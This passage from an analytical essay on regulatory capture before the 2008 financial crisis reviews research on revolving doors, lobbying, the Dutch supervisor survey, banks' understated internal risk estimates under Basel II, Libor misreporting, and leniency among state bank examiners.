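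They also looked for favours directly by comparing fines and other enforcement in the two years before and after each appointment. They found little sign that agencies had gone easier on the firm, and concluded that any quid pro quo "is not flagrant". That cautious wording is right, since they could see only public enforcement. As Lucca and colleagues explain, supervisors typically deal with banks in good standing through private letters and agreements. If an examiner had let a highly rated bank off with a mild letter in 2005, it would not appear in either study's data. Many of the official inquiries described this kind of leniency.

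Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang also found a pattern closer to schooling than to capture among senior officials across the federal government. Officials who moved between government and business were more active as regulators, which the researchers attribute to a wish to build skills and a reputation that private employers would value. Many of these officials came from less affluent families and grew wealthy during their careers, so the money mattered to them, but it did not generally seem to make them lenient.

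These results make it harder to argue that supervisors were lenient with banks before 2008 in exchange for later jobs. They also show that agencies can influence banks through the people banks hire. A former supervisor who makes her new employer more cautious may have kept her old agency's outlook, much as a former banker may keep her bank's.

### Lobbying and risky mortgages

Firms can use material rewards and pressures other than jobs. *A Fistful of Dollars* (Igan, Mishra and Tressel, 2011) matched lobbying by American lenders with the mortgages they made from 2000 to 2007. Lenders that lobbied harder on mortgage lending and securitisation lent more relative to borrowers' incomes, expanded their lending faster and sold a faster-growing share of their loans to investors.

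These lenders also did worse when the market turned. In 2008, more borrowers were behind on their payments in areas where the lobbying lenders had grown fastest. The lenders' shares fell unusually far during the rescue of Bear Stearns and the collapse of Lehman Brothers, then rose unusually far when the government announced its bailout. The rise was justified, because Igan and colleagues found that lenders that had lobbied were more likely to be rescued.

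The study is good evidence that the lenders taking the most risk cared most about the rules. It is weaker evidence that lobbying caused the risk-taking, since a lender that had already decided to make dangerous loans had more reason to lobby. It also cannot show how lobbying affected officials. A lobbyist may offer help with an election campaign, or she may bring figures showing that subprime borrowers are repaying on time. In the second case the lender is paying for a chance to change what officials believe, so evidence of lobbying is not always evidence of purely material capture.

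An earlier change in the law provides a clearer case of self-interest. In the 1970s and 1980s, American states gradually removed limits on where banks could open branches. Small banks stood to lose from competition with larger ones. Randall Kroszner and Philip Strahan found, in research that Veltrop and de Haan summarise, that states removed the limits later where small banks had a greater share of the market or were financially stronger. This pattern would be unlikely if legislators had simply come to believe in free competition. But the legislators were deciding between two groups of banks, whereas supervisors before 2008 faced banks that mostly wanted the same thing.

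Central bankers' careers may also affect interest rates. In *Bankers, Bureaucrats, and Central Bank Politics* (2013), the political scientist Christopher Adolph compared the careers of central bankers across rich countries and found that those who had worked in private finance tended to pursue lower inflation than those who had spent their careers in government. He suggests that this is because they kept beliefs from earlier jobs and wanted to please possible future employers. The first cause is socialisation and the second is a version of quid pro quo, and both can easily affect the same person.

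Adolph found that central bankers who had worked in finance preferred tighter policy, which seems to conflict with Buiter's complaint that the Federal Reserve cut interest rates too readily to please Wall Street. Both may be right, because lenders usually want low inflation but want help in a panic. If so, the interest rates banks prefer depend on economic conditions, and a preference for high or low rates is not enough to identify a captured central banker.

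### Reviewing a former employer's work

The best direct test of whether past employment matters comes from the SEC's reviews of company filings, which the law requires at least once every three years for every listed company. According to *The SEC Revolving Door and Comment Letters* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), SEC staff send a company comments when they think its disclosures need work, and the two sides may then negotiate over whether it must correct past filings or only improve future ones. This resembles bank supervision, where much also depends on how hard an official presses after the first answer.

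The accounting researchers Matthew Kubic, Sara Toynbee and Rui Silva collected 14 years of employment records for more than 250 of these reviewers. McCombs School of Business' *Revolving Doors Weaken SEC Oversight* reports that 76 percent of those who reviewed filings had a connection to one of the four largest accounting firms. Teams that included a reviewer whose old firm had audited the company flagged errors 16 to 19 percent of the time, depending on team size. Other teams flagged errors 32 percent of the time.

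Connected reviewers also asked fewer questions and pressed less often for corrections. Toynbee suspects they did this unintentionally. The effect was strongest in a reviewer's first three to five years at the SEC and then began to fade.

The timing helps to distinguish the explanations. If reviewers went easy on their old firms mainly to get a job there, the effect should last as long as they might want to go back, and perhaps grow as they prepared to leave. If they trusted their old firms' methods, or still felt loyal to old colleagues, the effect should weaken as those ties aged. It did weaken, which fits trust or loyalty better. Quid pro quo remains possible if most of the reviewers who hoped to return did so within a few years, leaving mostly those who had never wanted to.

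Part of the gap may exist simply because the largest accounting firms have clients with better accounts, which leaves reviewers fewer errors to flag. But that would not explain why the same kind of reviewer became more critical after several years at the SEC.

A bank examiner, by contrast, often works with one bank for years and judges the chance of future losses, where there may be no clear error to find. But if people miss errors in accounts they could have checked, they will probably find it at least as easy to accept an optimistic forecast that nobody can check yet.

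### A survey of Dutch supervisors

Veltrop and de Haan, who both had posts at the Dutch central bank, used an anonymous questionnaire to ask financial supervisors how they felt about the industry. They sent it to supervisors at the central bank, which checks whether the country's banks, insurers and pension funds are sound, and at the agency that oversees financial firms' conduct. About half of Dutch supervisors had come from the industry, and the 254 people in the analysis had spent an average of 4.9 years in it.

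The questionnaire measured several things on scales from 1 to 7:

- Identification with the financial sector, through six statements such as "when someone criticizes the financial sector, it feels like a personal insult". The average was 3.2, below the midpoint.
- Identification with being a supervisor, through four statements about the importance of the job and ties to other supervisors. The average was 4.5.
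- Performance at work, through statements about completing duties and meeting expectations. The average was 6.1.

Supervisors who had spent longer in finance identified more with the industry. The correlation of .17 is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small. Years in finance account for only about 3 percent of the differences in identification. In the full statistical model, a supervisor who had spent 6.4 more years in finance than a colleague scored about 0.18 points higher on the seven-point identification scale.

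Supervisors may come to identify with the industry through the job itself. In Veltrop and de Haan's results, those with longer service identified slightly more with the industry. The coefficient for time as a supervisor is 0.14, which is statistically significant and not much smaller than the 0.18 for time in finance. Yet Veltrop and de Haan write that identification did not depend on time as a supervisor, and so they doubt that agencies would gain by rotating staff regularly. The result in their table is what one would expect if officials absorb the industry's outlook through contact, as Buiter thought, although people who liked the industry may also have stayed in the job longer.

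The next step in the argument is that identification with finance makes supervisors worse at their jobs. The paper's text describes the coefficient as negative but omits the minus sign, printing it as .18. The table gives −0.17, so the direction is clear. The effect is again small, since a supervisor who scored one point higher on identification would rate her own performance about 0.1 points lower. The unadjusted correlation is only −.05, close to zero. The negative relationship emerges in a model that also includes identification with the profession. People who identify strongly with one group tend to identify with others too, which could hide a harmful effect in the simple correlation, but the result then depends on having chosen the right adjustments.

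Measuring performance was the survey's greatest difficulty. Because the survey was anonymous, Veltrop and de Haan could not ask managers about their staff. They asked supervisors how their boss would rate them, hoping that imagining someone else's opinion would make people less generous to themselves. These answers correlated only weakly (.17) with the formal annual ratings that supervisors reported, although the two measure roughly the same thing. Several people would not report their formal rating.

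More importantly, a boss's rating of a supervisor's performance does not measure strictness. In an agency where examiners are afraid to contradict their superiors, as Beim and McCurdy found at the New York Fed, a lenient supervisor might earn excellent ratings. The survey therefore supports the claim that work in finance is associated with a sense of belonging to it, but does not establish that this sense makes supervisors lenient.

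### Professional identity as a defence

The most useful result of the Dutch survey is that identifying with finance apparently did little harm to the performance of supervisors who also identified strongly with their own profession. The coefficients imply an effect of about −0.37 on performance for supervisors whose identification with their profession was one standard deviation below average, and about −0.03 for those one standard deviation above.

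If this is right, agencies can hire people who both understand banks and are independent of them. Veltrop and de Haan recommend training courses and professional associations for supervisors. They also cite William Berry's research from the 1970s on American utility regulators, which found less capture at commissions with bigger budgets and stricter recruitment. But they did not test any training course, and supervisors who already identify with their profession may differ from others in ways that no course would change, such as caring more about the public or having had better managers.

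*Supervising Your In-Group?*, a later paper by Veltrop and colleagues on the same two agencies, adds an experiment and studies leniency itself, which deals with the survey's most serious flaw. It found that supervisors who identified with the financial sector were more lenient. Past work in finance led to leniency indirectly, through this identification, and this indirect effect was again weaker among supervisors with a strong professional identity.

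This is the closest that research on supervisors comes to showing cognitive capture. It links an official's past in the industry to an attitude, and that attitude to how she does her job. The first link is the weakest, because no experiment can randomly assign people to spend ten years at a bank or elsewhere. People who admire banks may be more likely both to work at one and to be lenient later. The evidence also doesn't show what the supervisors believed about risk. Someone can feel loyal to bankers while thinking their loans are terrible, and officials' main error before 2008 was in judging the loans.

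Park, Lee and Hahl (2025), in *Mitigating ingroup bias in regulatory firms*, suggest that loyalty could affect judgment by leading inspectors to place unwarranted trust in clients who resemble them, and so to inspect those clients less thoroughly. An inspector could do this without wanting to help the client. Like the Dutch researchers, they examine whether a strong commitment to the profession makes a difference.

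### Would waiting periods help?

Many proposed reforms would make it harder to pass through the revolving door. American law already makes senior examiners wait a year before they can take paid work from a bank they supervised. Many federal employees face tighter restrictions on later jobs once their pay passes a certain level, and Joseph Kalmenovitz, Siddharth Vij and Kairong Xiao found in *Closing the Revolving Door* that salaries bunch just below that level. Some employees seem to accept lower pay to keep their options open, which is good evidence of a material motive, though wanting a job in the industry could make an official either lenient or strict.

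A waiting period after officials leave an agency should help most where quid pro quo is common. Even there it has a drawback, because agencies already struggle to keep their best-educated staff, and Lucca and colleagues warn that tighter restrictions could make such people harder to attract. If regulatory schooling matters more than quid pro quo, the waiting period might also remove a reason for officials to learn the rules thoroughly.

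As Veltrop and de Haan argue, a waiting period would be largely useless against socialisation, because a former banker brings her beliefs with her on her first day. The findings on SEC reviewers suggest another restriction, keeping new officials away from their former employers for several years. The SEC seems to do something like this already, but only briefly. A reviewer had a 3 percent chance of reviewing a company audited by her old firm in her first year, and a 25 percent chance in her second. Kubic thinks a longer gap could improve the reviews, while Toynbee points out that the SEC has few staff and needs people who know the industry.

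For bank supervisors, such a rule would also fail to guard against mistaken views that the whole industry shared. It could keep a former Citigroup employee from examining Citigroup, but she would still examine other banks that held similar mortgage securities and had similar reasons for thinking them safe. Moving her to another bank would help if she had become loyal to her old colleagues at Citigroup, but not if she had learned a mistaken view of mortgage risk there, because she would take it with her to every bank she examined.

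## What the banks' own models and data did to supervision

Even a supervisor who has never worked at a bank and has no friends at one may have to use a bank's own estimate of its risks, because the rules require it. Regulators began writing such rules in the 1990s. Once a supervisor had approved a bank's internal model, the model's output determined how much capital the bank had to hold. The bank gained if its assets looked safer than they were, whether by mistake or on purpose.

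### How internal models entered the rules

The Basel Committee's first agreement on capital, in 1988, sorted assets into a few broad groups. A bank needed $4 of capital for every $100 of mortgages and $8 for every $100 of loans to companies. It could lend to riskier companies, at higher interest, without holding more capital. Measuring risk more finely had a public purpose, and the banks already had models for doing so.

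The Committee first allowed banks' own models in its rules on trading. In 1993 it proposed fixed capital charges for the risk that a bank's shares, bonds and currencies would fall in price. Large banks replied that their own models measured this risk better. In January 1996 the Committee amended its agreement to let them use those models from the end of 1997.

The models estimate value-at-risk. If a bank's one-day value-at-risk is $50 million at the 99 percent level, it expects to lose more than that on only one trading day in a hundred. The amendment required a ten-day figure, which is about $158 million here if the bank uses the common method of multiplying by the square root of ten. The capital requirement was at least three times the ten-day figure, or about $474 million. If backtesting, which compares a bank's losses with its daily estimates, showed that losses had exceeded the estimate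 five or more times in a year, the multiplier rose, up to a maximum of four.

The SEC offered something similar to investment banks. Its *Alternative Net Capital Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2004), which took effect that August, let the largest securities firms calculate their deductions for risk with models they already used in their business. The SEC wrote that the new method "responds to the firms' requests", and expected it to lower the deductions. Of the 20 comment letters the SEC received, 17 came from financial firms or their representatives. One letter questioned using models if they would reduce capital.

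In return, the firms' parent companies agreed to let the SEC supervise the whole group. This suited firms with European business, since European law required group-wide supervision of an equivalent standard. The SEC also set limits that it thought some firms would find too conservative. A firm needed at least $1 billion of capital before deductions for risk, and had to notify the SEC if this capital fell below $5 billion.

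This rule did not scrap a limit of $12 of debt for every dollar of capital, although a popular account of the crisis says it did. The Baseline Scenario's *What Did the SEC Really Do in 2004?* (2012) traces the claim to 2008, when Lee Pickard, a former SEC official, blamed the rule for letting firms borrow much more. The *New York Times* and others repeated the claim, and the economist Andrew Lo later corrected it, citing a 2009 speech by the SEC's Erik Sirri.

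The 12-to-1 ratio was a warning level in an older test that the big firms had not used for decades. They used another test, which compared a firm's capital with the money its customers owed it. Both tests covered only the subsidiary that dealt in securities, whereas the famous ratios of 30 or 40 to 1 describe whole groups. Naked Capitalism's *Debunking the Myth* (2012) adds that investment banks borrowed as heavily in 1997 and 1998 as just before the crisis.

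The rule may still have done harm. The American Banker opinion piece *SEC exemption that fanned crisis remains on the books* points out that Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers both failed while using the new method. The SEC itself expected deductions to fall, so the firms could probably meet their requirements with less capital than before. This is a much smaller claim than saying the SEC removed a cap on borrowing.

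The Basel Committee extended the use of internal models to ordinary loans in Basel II, which it agreed in June 2004. Banks could use standard risk weights or, with their supervisor's approval, estimate themselves how likely each borrower was to default.

| Rule | Agreed or published | In force | What firms could model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market-risk amendment | January 1996 | From the end of 1997 | Losses on trading |
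| SEC programme for investment banks | June 2004 | From August 2004; the SEC ended its group supervision in September 2008 | Losses on trading and on derivatives partners who fail to pay |
| Basel II, Europe | June 2004 | From 2007, and from 2008 for the most advanced version | Losses on loans |
| Basel II, United States | June 2004 | Rule in force from April 2008; the first banks used it to set their capital in 2014 | Losses on loans |

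Congress's auditor, the GAO, reported in July 2009 that most American banks had not yet adopted Basel II's advanced methods for loans, so Basel II cannot explain why Citigroup or Washington Mutual had too little capital against their mortgages in 2007. The older trading models could have contributed to the shortfall, because banks held many mortgage securities in their trading accounts.

In Britain, Basel II arrived just early enough to affect the failure of Northern Rock. The FSA approved the bank's internal models at the end of June 2007. Four weeks later the bank announced that it had more capital than it needed and would raise its interim dividend by about 30 percent. The run came in September. Northern Rock failed because it could not renew its borrowing, not because of the dividend. But its supervisor had just agreed, on the basis of the bank's own models, that it could afford to pay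 out capital.

### How a default probability becomes a capital requirement

Basel II's formula for home loans shows how much could depend on one estimate. It uses three quantities:

- the probability of default (PD), the chance that a borrower defaults within a year;
- the loss given default (LGD), the share of the loan that the bank then loses;
- the correlation (R), which reflects how far borrowers tend to get into trouble together. The Committee fixed this at 0.15 for mortgages.

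The required capital, as a share of the loan, is:

K = LGD × N[(G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) ÷ √(1 − R)] − PD × LGD

N is the standard normal distribution, which turns a score into a probability, and G turns a probability back into a score. The part beginning with N gives the share of borrowers who would default in a year so bad that only one year in a thousand is worse. Multiplying by LGD turns this into a loss. The last term subtracts the loss expected in an average year, which the bank should cover from interest and reserves.

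In this example, a bank would lose 25 percent of each mortgage that defaulted. If it reports a PD of 1 percent, the expression in square brackets is (−2.326 + 0.387 × 3.090) ÷ 0.922, or −1.225, and N of that is 11 percent. The second column below gives the results if the bank reports 0.5 percent.

| | Reported PD of 1% | Reported PD of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers who default in the very bad year | 11.0% | 6.7% |
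| Loss in that year, as a share of the loans | 2.76% | 1.68% |
| Expected loss, which the formula subtracts | 0.25% | 0.13% |
| Required capital | 2.5% | 1.6% |
| Required capital on $10 billion of mortgages | $251 million | $156 million |

Halving the reported PD reduces the requirement by $95 million. The old rules would have asked for $400 million in either case.

A supervisor would struggle to catch this. Under the formula's assumptions, bad years are rare but very bad, so defaults are below average in most years. If the true PD is 1 percent, only about 0.58 percent of borrowers will default in a typical year. That is close to the 0.5 percent the bank reported, so the supervisor could watch the bank for several calm years without seeing anything wrong.

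Supervisors, not the bank, set the correlation, and an error there could matter even more. With a probability of default of 1 percent, raising the correlation from 0.15 to 0.30 raises the capital requirement from 2.5 to 5.4 percent. If house prices fall together across a country, as American prices did after 2006, a correlation of 0.15 may be far too low. A bank could then hold too little capital without misreporting anything, because the mistake would be in the supervisors' formula.

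### Whether the banks shaded their numbers

A forecast can be wrong without being dishonest. To find out whether banks had deliberately skewed their estimates, economists therefore checked whether the errors were larger when a bank had more to gain from them.

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) uses Germany's move to Basel II to study large company loans from 2008 to 2012. Of 1,603 banks, 45 adopted internal models. These banks moved their loans to the new system one portfolio at a time, as supervisors approved each model. Until a portfolio moved, the bank reported a probability of default (PD) for every borrower in it, but the PD did not affect the bank's capital. This allowed an unusually good comparison, because two banks could have lent to the same company in the same year with the PD affecting capital at only one of them.

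Banks' estimates of the same company's probability of default (PD) in the same year were 22 to 29 percent lower when the estimates affected capital requirements than when they did not. Yet the loans with the lower PDs carried similar or higher interest rates, which suggests that the banks knew the borrowers were no safer. Banks with less capital, which had the most to gain from a lower requirement, also assigned lower PDs to the same company.

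The estimates were also too low compared with later defaults. In the group of loans that looked safest, banks reported an average PD of 0.06 percent, but 0.53 percent of the borrowers defaulted. Some of that gap could be chance, because sorting loans by an imprecise estimate tends to put accidental underestimates in the safest group. But the banks underestimated defaults in every group. Behn and colleagues calculate that using actual default rates would have raised the requirement on the unsecured part of these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76 percent.

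An honest bank could also end up with estimates that were too low. Suppose three banks, each doing its best, put a company's chance of default at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 percent. The most optimistic bank needs the least capital, so it can offer the cheapest loan and win the business, and only its estimate enters the records. This might explain why the underestimates were concentrated in new loans, while the PDs on existing loans barely changed when a portfolio moved to the new system. This explanation fits the interest rates less well, because a bank that really thought a company was safer would normally charge it less.

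In the United States, Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, compared what 15 banks reported about the same borrowers between 2010 and 2013, using large loans that several banks had made jointly. Banks with less capital tended to report lower probabilities of default. The difference between banks with little capital and banks with more could reach one percentage point, enough to change the risk-weighted value of a typical loan by about a third.

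Plosser and Santos followed individual banks over time to check whether those with little capital were simply more optimistic than their peers. The link between low capital and low PDs remained. The weaker banks' PDs also matched up less closely with the interest rates they had set, as one would expect if they left bad news out of their reports. Some differences between banks are innocent, though. In *Banking on Disagreement*, Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement between joint lenders to their models, as well as to incentives and private information.

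The German and American studies differ on which borrowers' risk banks understated most. In Germany, the underestimates were proportionally largest for the safest companies, where a small cut in PD saves the most capital. In America, the gap between weak and strong banks' estimates was larger for riskier companies, where a bank must cut the PD further to save the same amount. Each study attributes its pattern to banks' desire to save capital. If that motive can explain both patterns, neither is strong evidence for it. The evidence from interest rates and bank capital is more persuasive.

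Trading gives a quicker test, because a bank learns each day whether its loss exceeded its estimate, called value-at-risk. In *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017) counted these excess losses at some of the largest American, European and Canadian institutions from 2002 to 2013. A bank with risky trades should report a high value-at-risk, so its losses should exceed the estimate no more often than a cautious bank's. But when a bank's capital fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more excess losses in the next quarter, compared with a quarterly average of 0.54.

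The banks that lost capital in 2008 may also have had the worst models, so Begley and colleagues used the threshold in the backtesting rule to separate bad models from deliberate underreporting of risk. A bank with four excess losses in the past year has a strong reason to avoid a fifth, which would bring closer scrutiny and a higher multiplier. A bank that already has five has less to lose from another. Its model is unlikely to be much worse, yet banks just above the threshold had almost five times as many excess losses in the next quarter as banks just below it.

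This is good evidence that incentives affected the numbers, though a fifth excess loss may also mean that a model has started to fail. Other evidence is mixed. Sizova finds that banks were slightly more likely to report switching to a trading model that raised their requirement than to one that lowered it, but the new models performed worse afterwards.

### Errors that banks and supervisors shared

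Most of the evidence that banks shaded their risk estimates comes from the crisis and the years after it. Before the crisis, their trading models looked too cautious, if anything. Losses should exceed a 99 percent model's estimate on 1 percent of days, or about 0.63 times in a quarter of 63 trading days. The banks that Begley and colleagues studied averaged 0.09 such losses per quarter from 2002 to 2006 and 1.52 from 2007 to 2009.

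A supervisor or bank that checked these models in 2006 by the method the rules prescribed would have found almost nothing wrong. The GAO explains that many models drew on recent price movements, and recent years had been calm. The data were genuine and, unlike the clean files in the earlier example, had not been selected to mislead. But according to one regulator the GAO consulted, the models' risk estimates may have fallen while the danger in some mortgage securities was growing.

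New products made the problem worse. Collateralised debt obligations had too little history to show how they would behave in a slump, so some firms used the record of company bonds with the same credit rating instead. Stress tests could have corrected for this, but many firms did not test for events severe enough to make them insolvent.

The SEC, which supervised Bear Stearns, missed the same risk that the firm did. Shortly before it collapsed in March 2008, Bear Stearns reported that it met its capital requirement and had much more cash and other liquid assets than the SEC required. Then lenders refused to lend to it even against good collateral. SEC officials told the GAO that neither they nor other regulators had foreseen this, and that they had never asked the investment banks to plan for it.

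Not all of these mistakes started with the banks. Kling, a former economist at the Fed and at the mortgage company Freddie Mac, argues in *Not What They Had in Mind* (2009) that regulators shared the market's illusions about mathematical models and securitisation. He adds that regulators had encouraged banks to rely on credit ratings, most recently through a change to the capital rules in January 2002. An examiner and a banker might therefore both have trusted a top-rated mortgage security because the rules encouraged it.

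It is also unclear why German supervisors missed the underestimates. Behn and colleagues find that their results fit either of two explanations, that the supervisors were naive or that the banks had captured them. But even a sceptical supervisor might have missed the pattern. The supervisors had hundreds of models to check and looked at them one at a time, which left little data for each. They also could not see the interest rates on individual loans, the best sign that a bank thought a borrower was riskier than it reported.

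Banks designed these models and supplied the estimates, so it is clear where the officials got their picture of risk. Most other evidence for cognitive capture leaves that source unclear. The officials may not have believed the estimates, however. A supervisor who privately doubted a model could still have to accept its results, because proving that an approved model was biased could take years.

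### Libor and the price of collateral

Officials also relied on banks for interest rates and prices. Libor, the London interbank offered rate, was meant to measure what large banks paid to borrow from one another, and contracts worth hundreds of trillions of dollars depended on it. Each working day, 16 banks told the British Bankers' Association, their trade body, what they thought they would pay to borrow dollars. The Association discarded the four highest and four lowest estimates and averaged the rest.

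Dropping the extremes protects the average against one liar, but not when most of the banks have the same reason to misreport. Some traders had long asked colleagues to submit rates that would make their own trades profitable. From August 2007 all the banks also had a reason to understate their rates, because a high rate suggested that other banks no longer trusted the bank submitting it.

Records that the New York Fed released in 2012 show that Barclays employees raised doubts about Libor with Fed staff several times from August 2007. On 11 April 2008 a Barclays employee said outright that the bank was not submitting an honest rate, because an honest one would attract unwanted attention. The staff reported this in a briefing the same day. On 1 June Timothy Geithner, the New York Fed's president, sent the Bank of England's governor, Mervyn King, a list of proposed reforms that included removing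 the incentive to misreport.

By then the Bank of England had heard something similar at a meeting it chaired in November 2007, where several market participants said that Libor had been lower than the rates at which banks were really lending. Paul Tucker, who chaired the meeting, told a parliamentary committee in 2012 that he had taken this as a sign of a malfunctioning market, not of dishonesty. His interpretation may have been reasonable, since banks were hardly lending to one another and nobody knew the true rate, but it was also the one most charitable to the banks.

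Officials had their own reasons to prefer a low rate. In October 2008 Tucker telephoned Bob Diamond, a senior Barclays executive, about the bank's high submissions. Diamond wrote in his note of the call that Tucker had said Barclays did not always need to appear so high. Some Barclays staff took this as an instruction to submit lower rates, but Tucker denied meaning it as one.

The New York Fed's staff do not seem to have been captured in what they believed, because they took the warning about Libor seriously and passed it on. But they still had to use Libor even though they knew it was unreliable. In September 2008 the Fed set the interest on its emergency loan to AIG at 8.5 percentage points above Libor. Thousands of private contracts used the same rate, and officials had no substitute ready.

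The Fed also depended on banks' prices in its emergency lending. In March 2008 it set up facilities to lend cash and Treasury securities to the dealers it trades with, taking mortgage securities and other assets as collateral. Many of these assets no longer had a reliable market price. Buiter pointed out that the Fed accepted the value given by the dealer's clearing bank, which handled the dealer's payments and securities. The Fed then lent somewhat less than that value, as a margin for safety.

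Buiter thought that dealers and clearing banks would be tempted to "offer pig's ear collateral but value it as silk purse collateral". Suppose a clearing bank values a security at $100 when it is worth $80. With a margin of 5 percent, the Fed lends $95 and loses $15 if the dealer fails. Daily revaluation would not help if the same clearing bank did it using the same method.

He identified a reason to cheat but did not show that anyone had cheated. The dealers repaid these loans in full, with interest, so the arrangement did not cost the Fed money. Repayment does not prove that the prices were fair, since they would have mattered only if a dealer had failed to pay. The Fed had also used this arrangement in its ordinary dealings, where most collateral was easy to price. It may have kept the routine after the conditions that made it sensible had gone, as the FOMC seems to have kept its confidence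 that it could clean up after bubbles.

### How much the banks shaped Basel II

Stijn Claessens, Geoffrey Underhill and Xiaoke Zhang came close to saying in *The Political Economy of Basle II* (2008) that banks wrote the rules that let them use their own models. If they did, the case for capture would be much stronger. In the paper's account, officials from a few rich countries developed the Basel II agreement in close consultation with large international banks, especially through the Institute of International Finance, the banks' global association. Poorer countries and smaller banks had much less say, and the result favoured the large banks.

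The German data support their point about who gained. Only the largest banks could afford to adopt internal models, and Behn and colleagues found that these banks then increased their lending by about 9 percent relative to the others. But this gain is weak evidence of influence, because the Basel Committee had deliberately set the capital requirement slightly lower for banks that used models, to compensate them for the cost.

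Kevin Young reached a different conclusion in *Transnational Regulatory Capture?* (2012), which examined what the lobbyists asked for and whether they got it. He found that banks had a great deal of access to the Basel Committee but often failed to get what they wanted.

The banks got only some of what they wanted in the final agreement. The industry wanted capital to depend on models of a bank's whole portfolio, which would have given it credit for spreading its risks. The Committee refused, partly because it thought most banks and supervisors could not manage the complexity. It also required banks to hold capital against losses from fraud, system failures and similar events, a requirement many of them had opposed. But in 2003 it accepted the industry's argument that capital should cover only unexpected losses, which is why the formula subtracts PD × LGD at the end. In the mortgage example,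 this change reduced required capital by 0.25% of the loans, or $25 million on $10 billion.

Young's evidence is strong against the claim that the banks dictated Basel II, but weaker against cognitive capture, because lobbying is most visible where banks and officials disagree. By the time they were arguing over the details, both accepted that a bank's own estimates were a good basis for its capital requirement. The banks had promoted that idea since at least 1993. Officials also had their own reasons for it, since the crude risk weights in the 1988 Basel accord had rewarded risky lending. Counting the banks' victories and defeats cannot show whether their promotion or the officials' reasons mattered more.

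### Limits on models in 2026

Regulators have since restricted internal models without abolishing them. In 2017 the Basel Committee agreed that banks could no longer use their own models for some assets, and it added two kinds of floor. One of these, the output floor, will eventually keep a bank's total risk-weighted assets from falling below 72.5 percent of the total under the standard weights. A bank that would need €10 billion of capital under the standard weights could then use its models to reduce that to no less than €7.25 billion.

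The input floors set minimum values for individual estimates, such as a PD of 0.05 percent for most company loans. That minimum would have done little to correct the estimates for the safest-looking German loans, where banks reported an average PD of 0.06 percent and the true default rate was nearly nine times as high. The output floor is a stronger protection because it does not depend on detecting which estimate is wrong.

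The European Union began phasing in the output floor at 50 percent in 2025. The floor is 55 percent in 2026 and should reach 72.5 percent in 2030. Britain has delayed its version until January 2027. The European Central Bank has also inspected models directly, in a review that began in 2017 and involved more than 200 on-site examinations and about 100 staff.

In the United States, the Dodd-Frank Act stops large banks from using models to reduce their capital below the standard minimum. The Fed also stress-tests these banks with its own models. In 2023 the American agencies proposed ending the use of banks' own models for ordinary loans, but began revising the plan after strong opposition from the banks.

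American banks' trading models still help determine how much capital they must hold, and the penalty from 1996 still applies. Global Trading's *JP Morgan slapped with capital penalty* reported in 2025 that the Fed had made JP Morgan hold billions of dollars more capital against its trading, after a volatile quarter in which American banks' losses exceeded their models' estimates more often than at any time since 2021. The programme that introduced the SEC's method has ended, but the six largest American securities firms still use the method to calculate their capital, according to American Banker.

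## Comparisons between supervisors, and before and after reform

If contact with banks captures supervisors, those with more contact should be more lenient toward similar banks. An agency should also be more lenient if it depends on bank fees, and harder to mislead if it has its own data. These predictions are hard to test fairly in America because a bank can choose its charter and therefore its supervisor. If the banks under a lenient agency fail more often, the agency may have let them take risks, or risky banks may have chosen it for its leniency.

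### Two examiners for the same bank

A 1994 law incidentally removed that choice for one group of banks. State-chartered banks had often faced both a state and a federal examination in the same year. To cut the duplication, Congress let state and federal examiners take turns, every 12 months or, at smaller banks, every 18. Because the schedule determines which examiners come next, federal examiners are no more likely than state ones to arrive just as a bank gets into trouble. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, used this rotation to compare the ratings that the two sets of examiners gave the same banks from 1996 to 2010. The ratings run from 1 (best) to 5 on a scale called CAMELS, named after the initials of the six things it covers, such as capital and management.

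The federal examiners, who came from the Fed or the FDIC, were tougher than the state examiners. They made 62 percent of the downgrades, while state examiners made 55 percent of the upgrades. A typical bank's rating worsened after a federal visit and partly recovered after a state one. The gap was widest in ratings of management quality, where examiners have the most discretion.

Banks also reported more bad loans and held more capital when a federal examiner was in charge, but their lending did not grow more slowly. A bank whose gap in ratings was one standard deviation wider was 40 percent more likely to end up in severe distress. Agarwal and colleagues concede that lenient state agencies were not assigned at random, so leniency may not have caused the failures. But the pattern is hard to explain if federal examiners were simply too harsh.

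"Inconsistent Regulators" considers three reasons for state leniency: concern for the local economy, lack of skill and money, and corruption, which it defines to include capture. Local unemployment had the largest effect. When it was one standard deviation higher, the gap between state and federal ratings was about 50 percent wider. States that spent more of their budget on training, or had more experienced examiners, came closer to the federal standard. Convictions of officials for corruption and rankings of state integrity laws did not predict leniency, and fewer examiners left for jobs in finance in lenient states than in strict ones.

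The economists found no support for corruption as the cause. But a year before, in the abstract of an earlier version, they had written that industry capture could explain some of the differences between states (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2012).

Their tests mostly concern material capture, though. We can't tell from a state's conviction rate for bribery whether its examiners have come to see a bank as its owner does. An examiner who eases off when unemployment rises may be protecting jobs, which is a legitimate aim, or may have accepted the bankers' argument that strict supervision destroys them. The finding on experience is harder to reconcile with Buiter's theory, which implies that years of contact should make examiners softer, although the sceptics may simply have stayed longest. The banks studied were also small, with average assets of between $95 million and $160 million in 1996,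 whereas Washington Mutual had about $300 billion when it failed.

### The OTS and IndyMac

Large lenders could still choose their supervisor, and the OTS depended on their fees. Washington Mutual's alone made up 12 to 15 percent of the agency's revenue, according to the Senate's investigation. In 2007 Countrywide, one of the country's largest mortgage lenders, moved to the OTS. Agarwal and colleagues, citing the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, explain that the OCC had begun to look harder at Countrywide's property appraisals, and that the Fed disliked its "option ARMs", mortgages that let borrowers pay so little each month that their debt grew.

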